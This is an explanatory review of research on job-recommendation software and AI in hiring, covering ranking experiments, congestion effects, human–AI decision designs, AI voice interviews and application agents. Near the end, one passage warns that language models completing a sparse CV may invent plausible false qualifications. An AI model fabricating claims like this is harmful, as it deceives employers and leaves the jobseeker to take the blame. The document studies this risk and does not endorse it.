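*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of job search on this reasoning and uses it to criticise the usual practice of training systems to predict clicks or applications. An application shows that the person thought the job worth applying for, but not how worthwhile they thought it. If Lena applies to both the building firm and the payroll office, the two jobs look the same in the records.

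In their model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is proportional to:

p × −ln(1 − a)

Here a is the chance that the person applies after seeing the vacancy, and p is the chance that an application succeeds. When a is small, the formula gives almost the same result as p × a, the chance that showing the vacancy leads to a hire. The two differ by 0.5% at a = 1% and by 39% at a = 50%. In the experiments below, people applied to less than 1% of the vacancies they saw, so a system that ranks vacancies by the predicted chance of a hire should come close to the best ranking.

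The model assumes that people know their chances when they decide whether to apply. That is doubtful, since the German jobseekers whom van den Berg and colleagues studied were too hopeful about finding work. If Lena overrates her chances at the museum, she may apply when she shouldn't, and a system trained partly on her applications will overrate the job too.

### Two French experiments on the ranking

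Bied and colleagues tested different ways of ranking vacancies with France Travail, the French public employment service, in the region around Lyon, starting from two rankings. The wish ranking scored how well each vacancy fitted the person's profile and search criteria, with occupation and skills making up two thirds of the score. The chance ranking used past hires to predict who would get which job. The two rankings had little in common. On average, the top vacancy in the chance ranking came 2,027th in the wish ranking, and the top vacancy in the wish ranking came 4,403rd in the chance ranking.

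In March 2022 the researchers invited about 102,000 jobseekers by email, and 18,947 opened a list of ten vacancies. The researchers randomly assigned each person the wish ranking, the chance ranking or one of three mixtures of the two. The middle mixture kept the half of a pool of vacancies that ranked higher on chance, then sorted that half by wish.

People clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies in the wish ranking and applied to 0.45%. The middle mixture raised clicks by about 15% and got the highest ratings. Applications were roughly 16% higher under both the middle mixture and the chance ranking, but the evidence for that is weak. Only three people got a job from the lists, which is too few to compare hiring.

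The wish ranking had the lowest ratings and the fewest clicks, even though it relied most on what people had asked for. But the employment service had set the weights, and the criteria people give when they register may be a poor guide to what they would accept. A preference form may therefore give jobseekers less control over their matches than it seems to.

For a second experiment, in June 2023, the researchers built new designs. One predicted applications, and another, Vadore.2, predicted hires but also used the wish criteria and the predicted applications. Among 30,973 participants, both drew about twice as many applications as the wish ranking.

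**Applications doubled, but hires did not clearly rise.** Every design led to very few hires per thousand vacancies shown. A mixture of Vadore.2 and the wish ranking had about three times the hiring rate of the wish ranking alone, but the evidence for this difference was borderline. No other design clearly differed from the wish ranking alone. Bied and colleagues point out that detecting such differences would take a sample several orders of magnitude larger.

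The researchers therefore used their model to estimate what each list was worth to jobseekers. Vadore.2 came close to the best possible ranking, and people who got its list were an estimated three times as likely to be hired from it as those who got the wish ranking were from theirs. This is weaker evidence than a count of hires, because the model defines the best ranking and the estimates rely on the tested programs' scores. Both experiments also gave everyone a list, so they can compare lists but can't show whether getting a list is better than getting none.

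### Suggestions on Sweden's largest job board

Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) included a group without recommendations in their study, *How can AI improve search and matching?* They worked with Platsbanken, the Swedish employment service's job board, from April 2021 to March 2022. Their system used only clicks, showing people vacancies that others with similar click histories had viewed, under the heading "Suggestions for you".

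The researchers randomly chose which half of about 1.9 million users could see suggestions and which half of 605,000 vacancies could appear in them.

| Outcome | Effect of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Clicks on recommended vacancies | +44% |
| All clicks | +0.4% |
| Applications to recommended vacancies | +31% |
| All applications | No clear change |
| Share of jobseekers who found work | +0.7% |
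| Hiring by firms with more recommended vacancies | No clear change |

Users mostly swapped one vacancy for another and did not search much more. The employment figure covers about 245,000 people who had registered with the service at some point. Without suggestions, 60.5% of them had some earnings in the following months. Suggestions raised this share by about 0.4 percentage points, or one extra person in work for every 250. Another abstract of the study, Le Barbanchon's *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, gives the relative gain as 0.6% instead of 0.7%. Both gains are small, but automatic suggestions cost very little per person.

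The extra work seems to have come at least partly from the suggested vacancies. Seeing a suggestion raised a jobseeker's chance of working for that employer by about 10%, from a base of only 0.04%. The rise was about 20% for unemployed people and for people who had not finished high school. The increase was concentrated among the least popular vacancies, where applicants face fewer rivals.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. If jobseekers found more work while firms hired no more people, some of them may have taken jobs that other jobseekers would otherwise have got. But a recommended vacancy got only about 2% more applications than one the system held back, and Le Barbanchon and colleagues warn that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect on firms' hiring.

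### Half a million people emailed and hardly any extra jobs

A French experiment shows more clearly that jobseekers' interest may not lead to work. La Bonne Boîte, a site run by the employment service, lists firms likely to hire, including firms that have not advertised a vacancy. For the experiment, the service emailed about 534,000 jobseekers links to particular firms in late 2019, while another 267,000 got no email (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024, *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*).

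A quarter of the first group clicked on a link. Over the next four months, 19% of those without an email found a job, and the emails raised that figure by less than 0.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The only sign of a gain was in the share finding short-term contracts, which rose by 0.14 percentage points from a base of 15%, a relative increase of about 1% that was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.09).

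The emails failed mainly because they persuaded few people to apply. In a survey, jobseekers said they had applied to 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, but Behaghel and colleagues estimate that they would have applied to 6.2% of those firms anyway. So 100 recommendations produced about one extra application. One application in 143 led to a hire, so there was one extra hire per roughly 14,000 recommendations.

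The software was much better at choosing firms than at getting jobseekers to apply to them. An application to a firm picked at random from the site's listings would have succeeded only one time in 386. Firms with above-median hiring forecasts hired applicants more than three times as often as the rest, yet jobseekers were only slightly more likely to apply to them. The forecasts therefore contained useful information that jobseekers lacked.

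To get more people to apply, the researchers suggest repeating the emails or having caseworkers pass on the recommendations.

### Suggesting occupations, and suggesting workers to employers

Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller tried suggesting occupations instead of particular jobs. They explain in a World Economic Forum piece (2016) that counselling generally helps jobseekers but may not be worth its cost, so they wanted advice that was personal but cheap. Their tool used records of job moves and similarities in skills to suggest alternatives to each jobseeker's usual occupation.

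About 300 people took part in the first study, published in 2019. *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Kostøl, 2023), a set of slides discussing the Swedish paper of the same name, reports that interviews went up but that the estimated effect on employment was too imprecise to be of much use. The increase in interviews is encouraging, but it doesn't show that more people found work.

A later British trial, Belot, Kircher and Muller's *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, put the suggestions directly into people's job-site searches. The estimated effects on finding a stable job and on reaching an earnings threshold were positive, and statistically significant among those who searched at least once. They were larger for people out of work longer. The tool could not have helped people who never searched, so leaving them out makes sense as long as the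 offer of advice did not change who searched.

In a 2017 experiment, John Horton recommended workers to employers in an online labour market, rather than jobs to jobseekers. Le Barbanchon and colleagues describe the result as easier recruitment, and Behaghel and colleagues cite it as evidence that such tools can help employers fill more vacancies. Employers can act on a recommendation by making an offer, while jobseekers must still compete for the job. But the work in that market was also done online, so the finding may not apply to jobs in hospitals or on building sites.

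### When everyone gets the same advice

Advice can help each person who gets it without creating any jobs. Suppose 100 unemployed electricians in a town compete for 20 jobs, and advice given to only ten of them doubles their chance of getting one. Employers would have filled all 20 jobs without the advice.

| | With advice | Without advice | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets advice | – | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 |
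| Ten get advice | 4 of 10 (40%) | 16 of 90 (18%) | 20 |
| Everyone gets advice | 20 of 100 (20%) | – | 20 |

An ordinary experiment would compare the two groups in the middle row and measure a gain of 22 points. But two of the four successful electricians took jobs that would otherwise have gone to others in the town, an effect economists call displacement.

Researchers can detect the harm to jobseekers who get no advice only if they also study a similar town where nobody gets it. In that town, 20% of electricians find work, compared with 18% of those without advice in the first town, so the harm is two percentage points. A good design therefore randomises both the share of jobseekers who get advice in each area and which jobseekers within the area get it.

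Real labour markets are less rigid than the one in this town. Some vacancies stay unfilled for lack of suitable applicants, and some firms will create a job for a good applicant, so displacement is seldom complete.

In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022) used the double design in Denmark. They gave unemployed people information on vacancies and suggested occupations through an online dashboard, and varied the share who received it by region. In regions where fewer than half received it, recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5% to 9.5%, according to a January 2023 version of the paper. This effect is far larger than those in Sweden or France.

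Altmann and colleagues found that where more jobseekers got the advice, they did each other substantial harm by applying for similar vacancies. A pilot with a tenth of jobseekers could therefore accurately measure the effect on that tenth but badly mislead a minister who wanted to offer the tool to everyone. The researchers call their findings a cautionary tale about expanding personalised advice.

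The Swedish results are more reassuring. For the last five months of the experiment, the researchers kept recommendations out of half of the paired local markets. In the other half, vacancies that the system withheld from recommendations got slightly fewer clicks and applications than vacancies in the markets without recommendations, but the difference could be due to chance. The firms that posted them employed no fewer people. These comparisons test for harm to vacancies and firms, not to jobseekers.

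A further test looked at jobseekers who saw no suggestions. They applied equally often to vacancies that the system was recommending to others and to those it held back, but they were 1.5% less likely to be hired for the recommended ones, which suggests that they faced more competition there. Le Barbanchon and colleagues calculate that this competition hardly reduced the advantage of users who saw suggestions over those who did not. But that comparison does not capture extra competition that hurts both groups equally, so the calculation cannot rule out a loss to jobseekers in general.

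The Danish and Swedish findings may both be right. Advice about occupations can lead many people to apply for the same few vacancies, whereas the Swedish lists differed from person to person and left out the most popular vacancies. Le Barbanchon and colleagues favour the first part of this explanation, though other differences between the two labour markets may also matter.

The French evidence is less settled. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2023) reported that more people found jobs overall because extra competition only partly offset the gains. In the 2024 paper, they say their estimates of displacement across local markets are too imprecise to be informative.

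They also varied the number of jobseekers to whom they recommended each firm. Firms recommended to about 41 jobseekers hired 0.77% of applicants, and those recommended to about 85 hired 0.66%, a fall of 13%. The researchers take this as a warning about congestion, but much of the fall is probably chance. The additional recommendations raised the number of applications per firm by only about 4%, so the success rate should have fallen by only about 4% even if firms had hired no one extra.

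### Spreading people across vacancies

Congestion can also make the ranking itself wrong. Lena's 5% chance at the building firm might be based on the usual 20 equally good applicants. If the site puts that vacancy at the top of many lists and 60 people apply, her chance falls to 1.7%. Value times chance then falls to 1.0, which moves the vacancy from the best of her three to the worst. Bied and colleagues deliberately left this problem out of their rankings, so their estimates may be too favourable for a system that everyone uses.

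The simplest remedy is to drop crowded vacancies. The Swedish system left out any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the past 30 days, which removed about 15% of the most popular ones. A fixed cutoff is crude because a warehouse hiring 50 people can use more applicants than a dentist hiring one receptionist. Kostøl asks whether using the filter also meant missing a chance to learn how well software could manage congestion by itself.

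Behaghel and colleagues instead worked out the recommendations for everyone in an area together. Their model favoured firms with strong hiring forecasts, reduced the value of each further applicant sent to the same firm, and penalised firms hiring in occupations far from the person's own. They then gave each pair of jobseeker and firm a probability, chosen to maximise total hires. A lottery with those probabilities decided which firms each person saw, so two similar people could get different lists.

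The most recent test comes from Timee, a Japanese app for single shifts, which firms fill on a first-come, first-served basis without interviews. Workers save the jobs they like and are notified when the firm posts a new shift. The app used to recommend the 16 jobs that each worker was most likely to save. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this sends people towards popular jobs that rarely have a shift available.

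Their remedy gives each job points according to its recent need for workers:

points = 50 × places posted + 125 × places left unfilled

A warehouse that posts ten places and fills six gets 1,000 points, while a café that posts two and fills both gets 100. In the simplest version, the warehouse may appear on ten times as many lists as the café. The version Timee used runs faster and carries points over from one round to the next. Jobs with more points stay available longer while the program fills the lists, and each worker gets the available jobs they are most likely to save.

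In simulations, 57.6% of workers looking for a shift found one under the old ranking. Capping recommendations at the same number for every job raised this to 64.2%, and the new ranking raised it to 70.0%. These figures describe the market after workers have had time to build new lists of saved jobs.

Timee then switched one prefecture, Aomori, to the new ranking for a month from 12 January 2026 and kept the old ranking in neighbouring Iwate. Aomori gained about nine matches a day compared with Iwate. Sekiya and colleagues do not publish the usual number of matches, so the relative size of the rise is unclear. The share of posted places that workers filled stayed at about 85%, which left little room for improvement. But the extra matches may also mean that firms posted more shifts, or that workers found shifts through recommendations that they would otherwise have found by searching.

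The field test compared one prefecture with just one other, so a busy month at a few large employers in Aomori could produce the same result. The test is encouraging, but it is far from enough to confirm the simulation's 12-point gain.

Workers in Aomori were slightly more likely to save a job the app showed them, apparently because the new ranking repeated the same suggestions less often. Spreading workers across jobs therefore did not seem to give them lists they liked less. Ordinary hiring also differs from hiring on Timee, where firms must take whoever comes first and gain nothing from a queue. An employer who chooses among applicants may lose a good one if a site limits how many people see the vacancy.

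### A second-best vacancy for the good of others

When a recommendation list steers people away from crowded vacancies, it may be unclear whose interests the list serves. Suppose Maria and Jonas each have time for one application. Both prefer job X, which is worth 100 points to each of them. If both apply, each has a 50% chance of getting it, which is worth 50 points on average. Jonas could instead apply for job Y, which he would certainly get.

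If Y is worth 80 points to Jonas, recommending it to him makes both him and Maria better off. He prefers X, but applying for Y gets him 80 points instead of an average of 50, and Maria gets X for certain. If Y is worth only 40 points to him, the total still rises from 100 to 140, but Jonas loses 10 points while Maria gains 50.

Much of what looks like steering for the common good may be of the first kind, and a system that predicted competition correctly would recommend Y for Jonas's own sake. But the software also has to measure whether Y is worth 80 points to him or 40. The poor results of the French wish ranking suggest that these systems are worst at measuring how much people value different jobs.

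Even when Jonas does lose, a public employment service still has reason to steer him. It owes Maria as much help as him, and sending them both to X would waste Y. Jonas can still search for X himself. If the service spreads such losses across jobseekers, he may also gain next time, when someone else is steered away from a job he wants.

But the losses may keep falling on the same people. A system that aims for the most hires will tend to reserve good vacancies for the people most likely to get them, and may always steer weaker candidates elsewhere. It may also count a three-week contract the same as a permanent job. Behaghel and colleagues maximised expected hires, and the only gain they found was in short-term contracts. A commercial job board has a weaker case for steering Jonas than a public service does, since it may be doing so to suit the employers who pay it.

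People who want jobseekers like Jonas to have control could accept some steering if the jobseekers knew about it. None of the three systems that spread jobseekers out seems to have told them it was doing so. The Swedish system showed its list under the heading "Suggestions for you" and left out the most popular vacancies. The French emails said that the site "has selected for you several firms" and indicated when a firm was looking for "a profile close to yours" instead of an exact match, but they did not mention the limits on how many people the site sent to each firm. Timee did not tell workers which ranking they were getting.

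During an experiment, researchers have a reason not to explain how a list is ordered, because the explanation could change how people respond. That reason no longer applies once the system is permanent. The heading "Suggestions for you" implies that the order reflects only the person's interests, and if it doesn't, the site should disclose that. One sentence would be enough, such as "This list takes into account how many other people are likely to apply."

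Some people who read this will surely look for the popular vacancies, which could bring back the crowding. But if Y is worth 80 points to Jonas, learning that X is crowded gives him a good reason to choose Y. If Y is worth only 40, the steering depends on his not knowing, and a public service that relies on that is allocating him rather than advising him.

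## Designs between advice and decision

A plain list leaves every choice to the person who reads it, and a fully automatic system leaves that person none. Employers and employment services can also use something in between, by limiting when the software gives its output, which cases it handles or what it may do alone. Seven such designs address different problems, and an employer can combine them:

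| Design | What the software does | What the person does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Hides its score until the person has recorded a view | Judges, sees the score, may revise | Automation bias |
| Selective advice | Recommends only where that improves the person's choice | Decides every case | Advice that spoils good judgement |
| Advance only | Moves people forward but never rejects them | Reviews everyone else | Suitable people whom reviewers overlook |
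| Evidence gathering | Interviews or tests people | Judges the evidence and decides | Thin or uneven information |
| Clear cases automated | Accepts or rejects when the score is clear | Decides doubtful cases, audits a sample | Too many cases to read |
| Explained overrides | Recommends | Decides, and gives a reason for departing from the recommendation | Careless overrides |
| Agent with limits | Applies for jobs or contacts people | Sets the limits in advance | Time spent on routine steps |

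### Judging before or after the software

A recruiter who records a view before seeing the score can compare the two, and if they differ, one of them needs checking. The record also shows how often the score changes the recruiter's mind, which an ordinary file does not.

The caseworkers in Fribourg worked in this order, and the software's prediction still influenced whom they met early. But no group of caseworkers saw the prediction first, so the project can't show whether the order made a difference.

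Judging first also saves no reading time. Reading 400 profiles at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours, so the design suits shortlists, contested rejections and meetings that would take place anyway.

Jobindex does the reverse and shows recruiters the software's list before they search for candidates themselves. Kaya and Bogers report that recruiters look at about 106 CVs per vacancy. Of the people they contact, 15% reply that they are interested, 14% decline and 71% do not answer. Jobindex trained the software on these replies, so its score partly reflects how likely a candidate is to be interested, which is different from how well they would do the job.

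In a companion paper on the same system, Kaya and Bogers studied how recruiters adopted the list over 17 months and 41,390 vacancies, according to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. Habit and distrust of AI slowed adoption at first. They conclude that, over time, combining the list with the recruiters' own searches showed "considerable promise" across many kinds of vacancies and recruiters.

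That conclusion is only suggestive, because recruiters chose when to use the list. A randomised trial would avoid this problem. J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market* describes one in which advisers at a public employment service get AI suggestions while drawing up shortlists for employers. The researchers randomise first across small markets, each a sector in one area, and then across firms within each market. This lets them check whether faster hiring at one firm slows hiring at others.

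### Advising only where advice helps

People and software together often make worse decisions than the better of the two would make alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that compared people alone, software alone and both together. The combination did best in only 16 of them.

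McLaughlin and Spiess think part of the reason is that developers build software to make the best decision by itself, then give its output to someone who may not follow it. Their method instead chooses recommendations by their effect on the person's decisions. For a manager who is hiring, it works as follows:

1. The software has three possible outputs for each applicant: recommend hiring, recommend against hiring, or give no recommendation.
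2. The designer considers what the manager would do under each output. Two possible decisions under three outputs make eight patterns. The manager may, for example, ignore the software, follow it or do the opposite.
3. The designer assumes that a recommendation never pushes the manager the other way. That leaves four patterns, which two facts describe. A is the manager's decision without a recommendation (1 for hire, 0 for reject), and C is whether the manager would follow a recommendation (1 for yes, 0 for no).
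4. The manager's actual decision follows from these facts. If there is a recommendation and C is 1, the manager does what it recommends. Otherwise the manager does A.
5. The designer chooses the recommendations that give these decisions the highest expected value.

The objective in the last step has three parts:

expected value = average value of the manager's own decisions (A)
+ average of gain × (1 − A) × C, counting only "hire" recommendations
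− average of gain × A × C, counting only "reject" recommendations

The gain is the value of hiring an applicant minus the value of rejecting them, and each average is over all applicants. The term (1 − A) × C equals 1 only for an applicant whom the manager would reject without advice but hire with it. A recommendation adds nothing if the manager ignores it or would have made the same choice anyway.

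Suppose the software can't tell ten applicants apart, and six of them are good. The manager has spoken to all ten, knows that four are good and will hire those four whatever the software recommends. The manager would reject the other six, two of whom are good, but would hire any the software recommended. Each good hire adds 1 point and each bad hire subtracts 1 point.

Without advice, the manager scores 4. Software built to decide alone would recommend hiring all ten, because most of them are good. The manager would then hire six good people and four bad ones, and score 2. The manager does better with no recommendation, even though the recommendation to hire is right for six of the ten.

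The hard part is learning how people respond to recommendations. Records of decisions made without software do not show this, and the response may change with the design, since a manager who notices that the software recommends almost everyone may start ignoring its advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a designer can assume people follow advice mainly where they would otherwise decide badly, and train the software on their mistakes. Alternatively, they suggest randomising the recommendations and measuring which ones lead to better outcomes.

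The method also assumes that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the yes-or-no decision. McLaughlin and Spiess note that this assumption fails if advice changes effort or timing. It would have failed in Fribourg, where the predictions affected the timing of caseworkers' meetings with jobseekers.

### Twenty-five hiring decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online hiring game. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 hypothetical applicants, some good and some bad. They knew which role each applicant wanted, while the software had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Participants could consult a chart showing how role and type together determined quality.

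Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. Participants earned a $2 bonus if their decision on one randomly chosen applicant was correct. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,083 people who finished the study to one of five versions:

| Version | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
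| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

The predictive version made the best decisions that software could make alone. The complementary version assumed that participants would hire engineers anyway, so it based its advice only on the other applicants. This changed the recommendation only for type E, yet accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points. Participants with any of the last three versions did better than either people or software alone.

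The benefit of withholding advice was less clear. It raised accuracy when added to the predictive version, but the complementary version that gave advice on every applicant did at least as well as the one that sometimes withheld it. A perfectly rational person using complementary triage would have made one mistake in 25 decisions, while participants made about five. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people cope less well with more complicated advice.

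The game shows that the approach can work under favourable conditions. Real managers have no chart of how good each kind of applicant is, and about 35% of the people who started the survey failed a comprehension question and could not go on. The experiment involved no recruiters or real applicants, so it did not test selective advice in employment.

### AI interviews with human decisions

Software can also collect the evidence and leave the judgement to a person. The best test of this is *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a study with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for large firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two.

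The AI and the human recruiters followed the same interview guide, which covered topics such as experience, career goals and working hours. The AI told applicants at the start that it was not human and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
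|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group got about one extra offer per 100 applicants, a relative rise of 12%. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be lower in quality.

One reason for the rise seems to be that the AI collected more evidence. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human interviewers. Recruiters cut short about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant did not meet a requirement, which happened in only 7% of AI interviews. The AI was also more consistent from one applicant to the next.

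Recruiters may also have judged the two kinds of interview differently, since they knew who had conducted each one and gave slightly higher scores to the AI's interviews than to their own. But lower standards alone do not seem to explain the extra hires, because people hired that way should have left sooner. After a month, 60% of the people in the AI group who accepted an offer were still employed, compared with 57% in the human group. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hires' productivity did not fall.

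The design did not save the firm time overall. Among successful applicants who applied remotely, the AI reached people sooner, but recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview and 2.6 days after their own. The whole process took 22 days with an AI interview and 19 with a recruiter's. A recruiter who did not conduct the interview has to review the recording or transcript, and those reviews can pile up. The AI is not always cheaper either. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a recruiter's interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03.

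About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% failed for technical reasons. Applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly overall, though they found the AI less natural. In a survey after the interviews, about 3% of respondents interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it.

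Long interviews may put off more people. *Better together*, a 2025 recruitment paper with the same main title as the article on the AI Act, describes an experiment in which 4,323 applicants for four jobs were all invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. About a quarter of them (1,108) completed it. An employer that considers only applicants who complete such an interview could lose three quarters of them before a person or a program has judged any.

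In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian suggests that current voice AI suits structured jobs with many applicants, and he advises caution about other kinds of work.

### What applicants chose, and what the choice revealed

In the group that could choose, 78% of applicants picked the AI. The share was 82% among those who applied remotely and 69% among those who came to a recruitment site. A likely reason is that the AI was available at any hour. The set-up may also have favoured the AI, which phoned remote applicants who had not replied, explained how it worked and then asked them to choose.

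Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language and 47.5 out of 100 for reasoning, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a human. An employer that noticed this could hold that choice against an applicant, even one who chose the AI only because they worked during the day.

Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi of what happens when applicants can choose between an AI and a human interviewer. In the model, employers who ignore that choice hire more people, including more who suit the job badly. If employers use the choice as information about the applicant, they and strong applicants gain, while weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. This complicates the case for letting applicants opt out of AI interviews, because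 opting out can affect how the employer judges them.

An employer could hide an applicant's choice of interview from whoever makes the decision. In the remote interviews, recruiters knew when an AI had conducted the interview but not whether the applicant had asked for it. This worked only because the firm also assigned many applicants to the AI at random. If every applicant could choose, recruiters would know that anyone interviewed by the AI had chosen it.

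### Overrides that need a reason

Requiring a reason for each override is meant to make people think before they depart from a recommendation. It also produces useful records. For example, the records kept by Sweden's employment service revealed facts and eligibility rules that its software could have used.

The Swedish data can't show whether the requirement improved decisions, because there was no comparison group that could override without explaining.

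Having to give reasons could also discourage recruiters from overriding the AI when they should, as may have happened in Poland's job centres, where staff had to justify changes. An employer could reduce this problem by asking for reasons in a random share of all cases, including those where the recruiter agrees with the AI, and by asking before the recruiter sees the recommendation.

### Software that can advance people but not reject them

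Cowgill's experiment on hiring software engineers directly tested this design, and the software found good candidates whom human screeners would have rejected. But the rule protects the other applicants only under two conditions. First, the firm must have interview slots left after the software advances its candidates. If there are eight slots and the software fills all eight, it has in effect rejected everyone else. Second, reviewers must judge the remaining applicants without knowing that the software didn't advance them, or they may treat that as a bad sign.

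### Automating the clear cases

Letting software reject people as well saves more time, but in the EU automatic rejections would usually need to fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The time saved also depends on how many cases are clear-cut.

In *The Algorithmic Barrier*, Fofanah (2026) ran a small simulation with 1,000 artificial pairs of CVs and jobs, half of them good matches. A keyword filter rejected 239 of the 500 qualified candidates, mostly because they used different words for the same skills. A program that compared meanings rejected only 51 but passed many more unqualified people. By Fofanah's figures, a person using this program would have to read about 740 CVs instead of 290.

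The same figures suggest that few cases may be clear enough for software to decide. At the strictest setting, the program advanced about 57 candidates, 96% of them qualified. At a lenient setting, it rejected about 66, including about five who were qualified. If software accepted the first group and rejected the second, a person would still have to decide nearly 880 of the 1,000 cases. A better model would leave fewer, and artificial CVs are a poor guide to real ones. Fofanah concludes that such software should find candidates for people to review and should not accept or reject anyone on its own.

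A clear score can also rest on incomplete information. Zhao and Wei propose marking each requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown. If a CV does not mention a work permit, that requirement would count as unknown rather than failed. A case that scores low because information is missing would then go to a person. They present this as a design proposal and have not validated it.

McLaughlin and Spiess's game gives another reason to be careful about automating clear cases. In the two triage versions, the software gave advice only on the clearer types, and participants could overrule it. They did better than if the software had decided those cases automatically and people had decided the others unaided. The participants had useful information that the software lacked, as some recruiters do. None of this is a field test of automating clear cases in employment.

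### The 400 profiles again

An example with invented numbers shows how much the designs can differ. Suppose that 50 of the 400 people whose profiles the software retrieved for the vacancy are suitable. The firm invites everyone who passes the sift to take a short online test, then uses the results to choose eight people to interview.

| Software score | People | Suitable people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 20 |
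| Middle | 120 | 20 |
| Low | 240 | 10 |

The recruiter spends five minutes on each profile, wrongly rejects 20% of the suitable people and wrongly passes 10% of the others.

With a ranked list, the recruiter reads only the 40 high scorers, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. The recruiter misses 4 of the 20 suitable people on the list and never sees the other 30.

Under the advance-only design, all 40 high scorers go straight to the test, and the recruiter reads the other 360 profiles. The recruiter misses 6 of the 30 suitable people among those 360.

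If the firm automates the clear cases, the high scorers go straight to the test and the software rejects the low scorers. The recruiter reads the 120 in the middle and misses 4 suitable people. The recruiter also audits a random 24 of the 240 low scorers. On average, this recovers 0.8 of the 10 suitable people in that group (10 × 10% × 80%), leaving 9.2 rejected.

| Arrangement | Suitable people missed (of 50) | Reviewer hours | People invited to the test |
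|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | 34 | 3.3 | 18 |
| Recruiter reads everything | 10 | 33.3 | 75 |
| Advance only | 6 | 30 | 97 |
| Clear cases automated, with audit | 13 | 12 | 69 |

The advance-only design misses the fewest people, but it takes nine times as long as the ranked list. A firm that can spare only 3 hours and 20 minutes might let the software advance the high scorers and have staff read 40 profiles from the middle group. It would then miss about 25 suitable people instead of 34. But 320 people would get no invitation and no review, so the software would have rejected them in practice. A rule that software may never reject anyone therefore has little effect unless it also requires somebody to read the remaining profiles.

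Automating the clear cases misses far fewer suitable people than the ranked list does, even though the software rejects most of the low scorers. The ranked list formally rejects nobody, but it leaves 30 of the 50 suitable people unseen. A law that is stricter about automatic rejections than about rankings could lead a firm to choose the ranked list, which misses more suitable people.

The result depends on how many suitable people have low scores. If there were 30 such people instead of 10, with everything else the same, the automated design would miss about 32 people. The audit is meant to reveal this problem, but 24 profiles are too few. Even with ten suitable people among the low scorers, the audit has a more than 40% chance of finding none of them. A firm would have to combine audits from many vacancies, and the auditors should not see the scores. The audit mainly helps future applicants,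 because nine out of ten people in the low group never get a second look.

### Agents that apply for jobs or contact candidates

An agent acts for its user without asking each time. A jobseeker's agent can fill in and send applications, while a recruiter's agent can search for candidates and write to them. A jobseeker might allow the agent to apply only for jobs in certain occupations that pay at least a minimum wage, to send no more than ten applications a week, and to use only facts the jobseeker has confirmed.

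The last limit matters because language models can invent qualifications. Zhao and Wei warn that a model asked to complete a sparse CV may add plausible but false claims about the person's past. The jobseeker would probably take the blame if the employer found out.

A user could instead approve every action, as in the version of Apply For Me that Indeed kept. Zhao and Wei describe a similar check in a fictional search for an engineer. The agent drafts a message but cannot send it until a recruiter has seen the pool of candidates, the filters, the evidence and the remaining doubts. They warn that such approval can become a formality.

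*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of a job platform's AI writing tool, found that workers sent most AI-written cover letters with little or no change. Those who already wrote well spent more time editing. Requiring jobseekers to approve a draft may therefore work least well for the people who most need to check it.

Agents could also make applications less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) estimates from experiments that employers and investors become 4% to 9% less accurate at screening applicants and company founders who can use ChatGPT. Accuracy improved for people from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because the tool removed language errors that had hidden their ability. *Signaling in the Age of AI* suggests that employers may turn to evidence that is harder to fake, which could favour established workers over newcomers.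 Both studies concern AI help with writing, so neither tests an agent that applies for jobs within limits its user has set.

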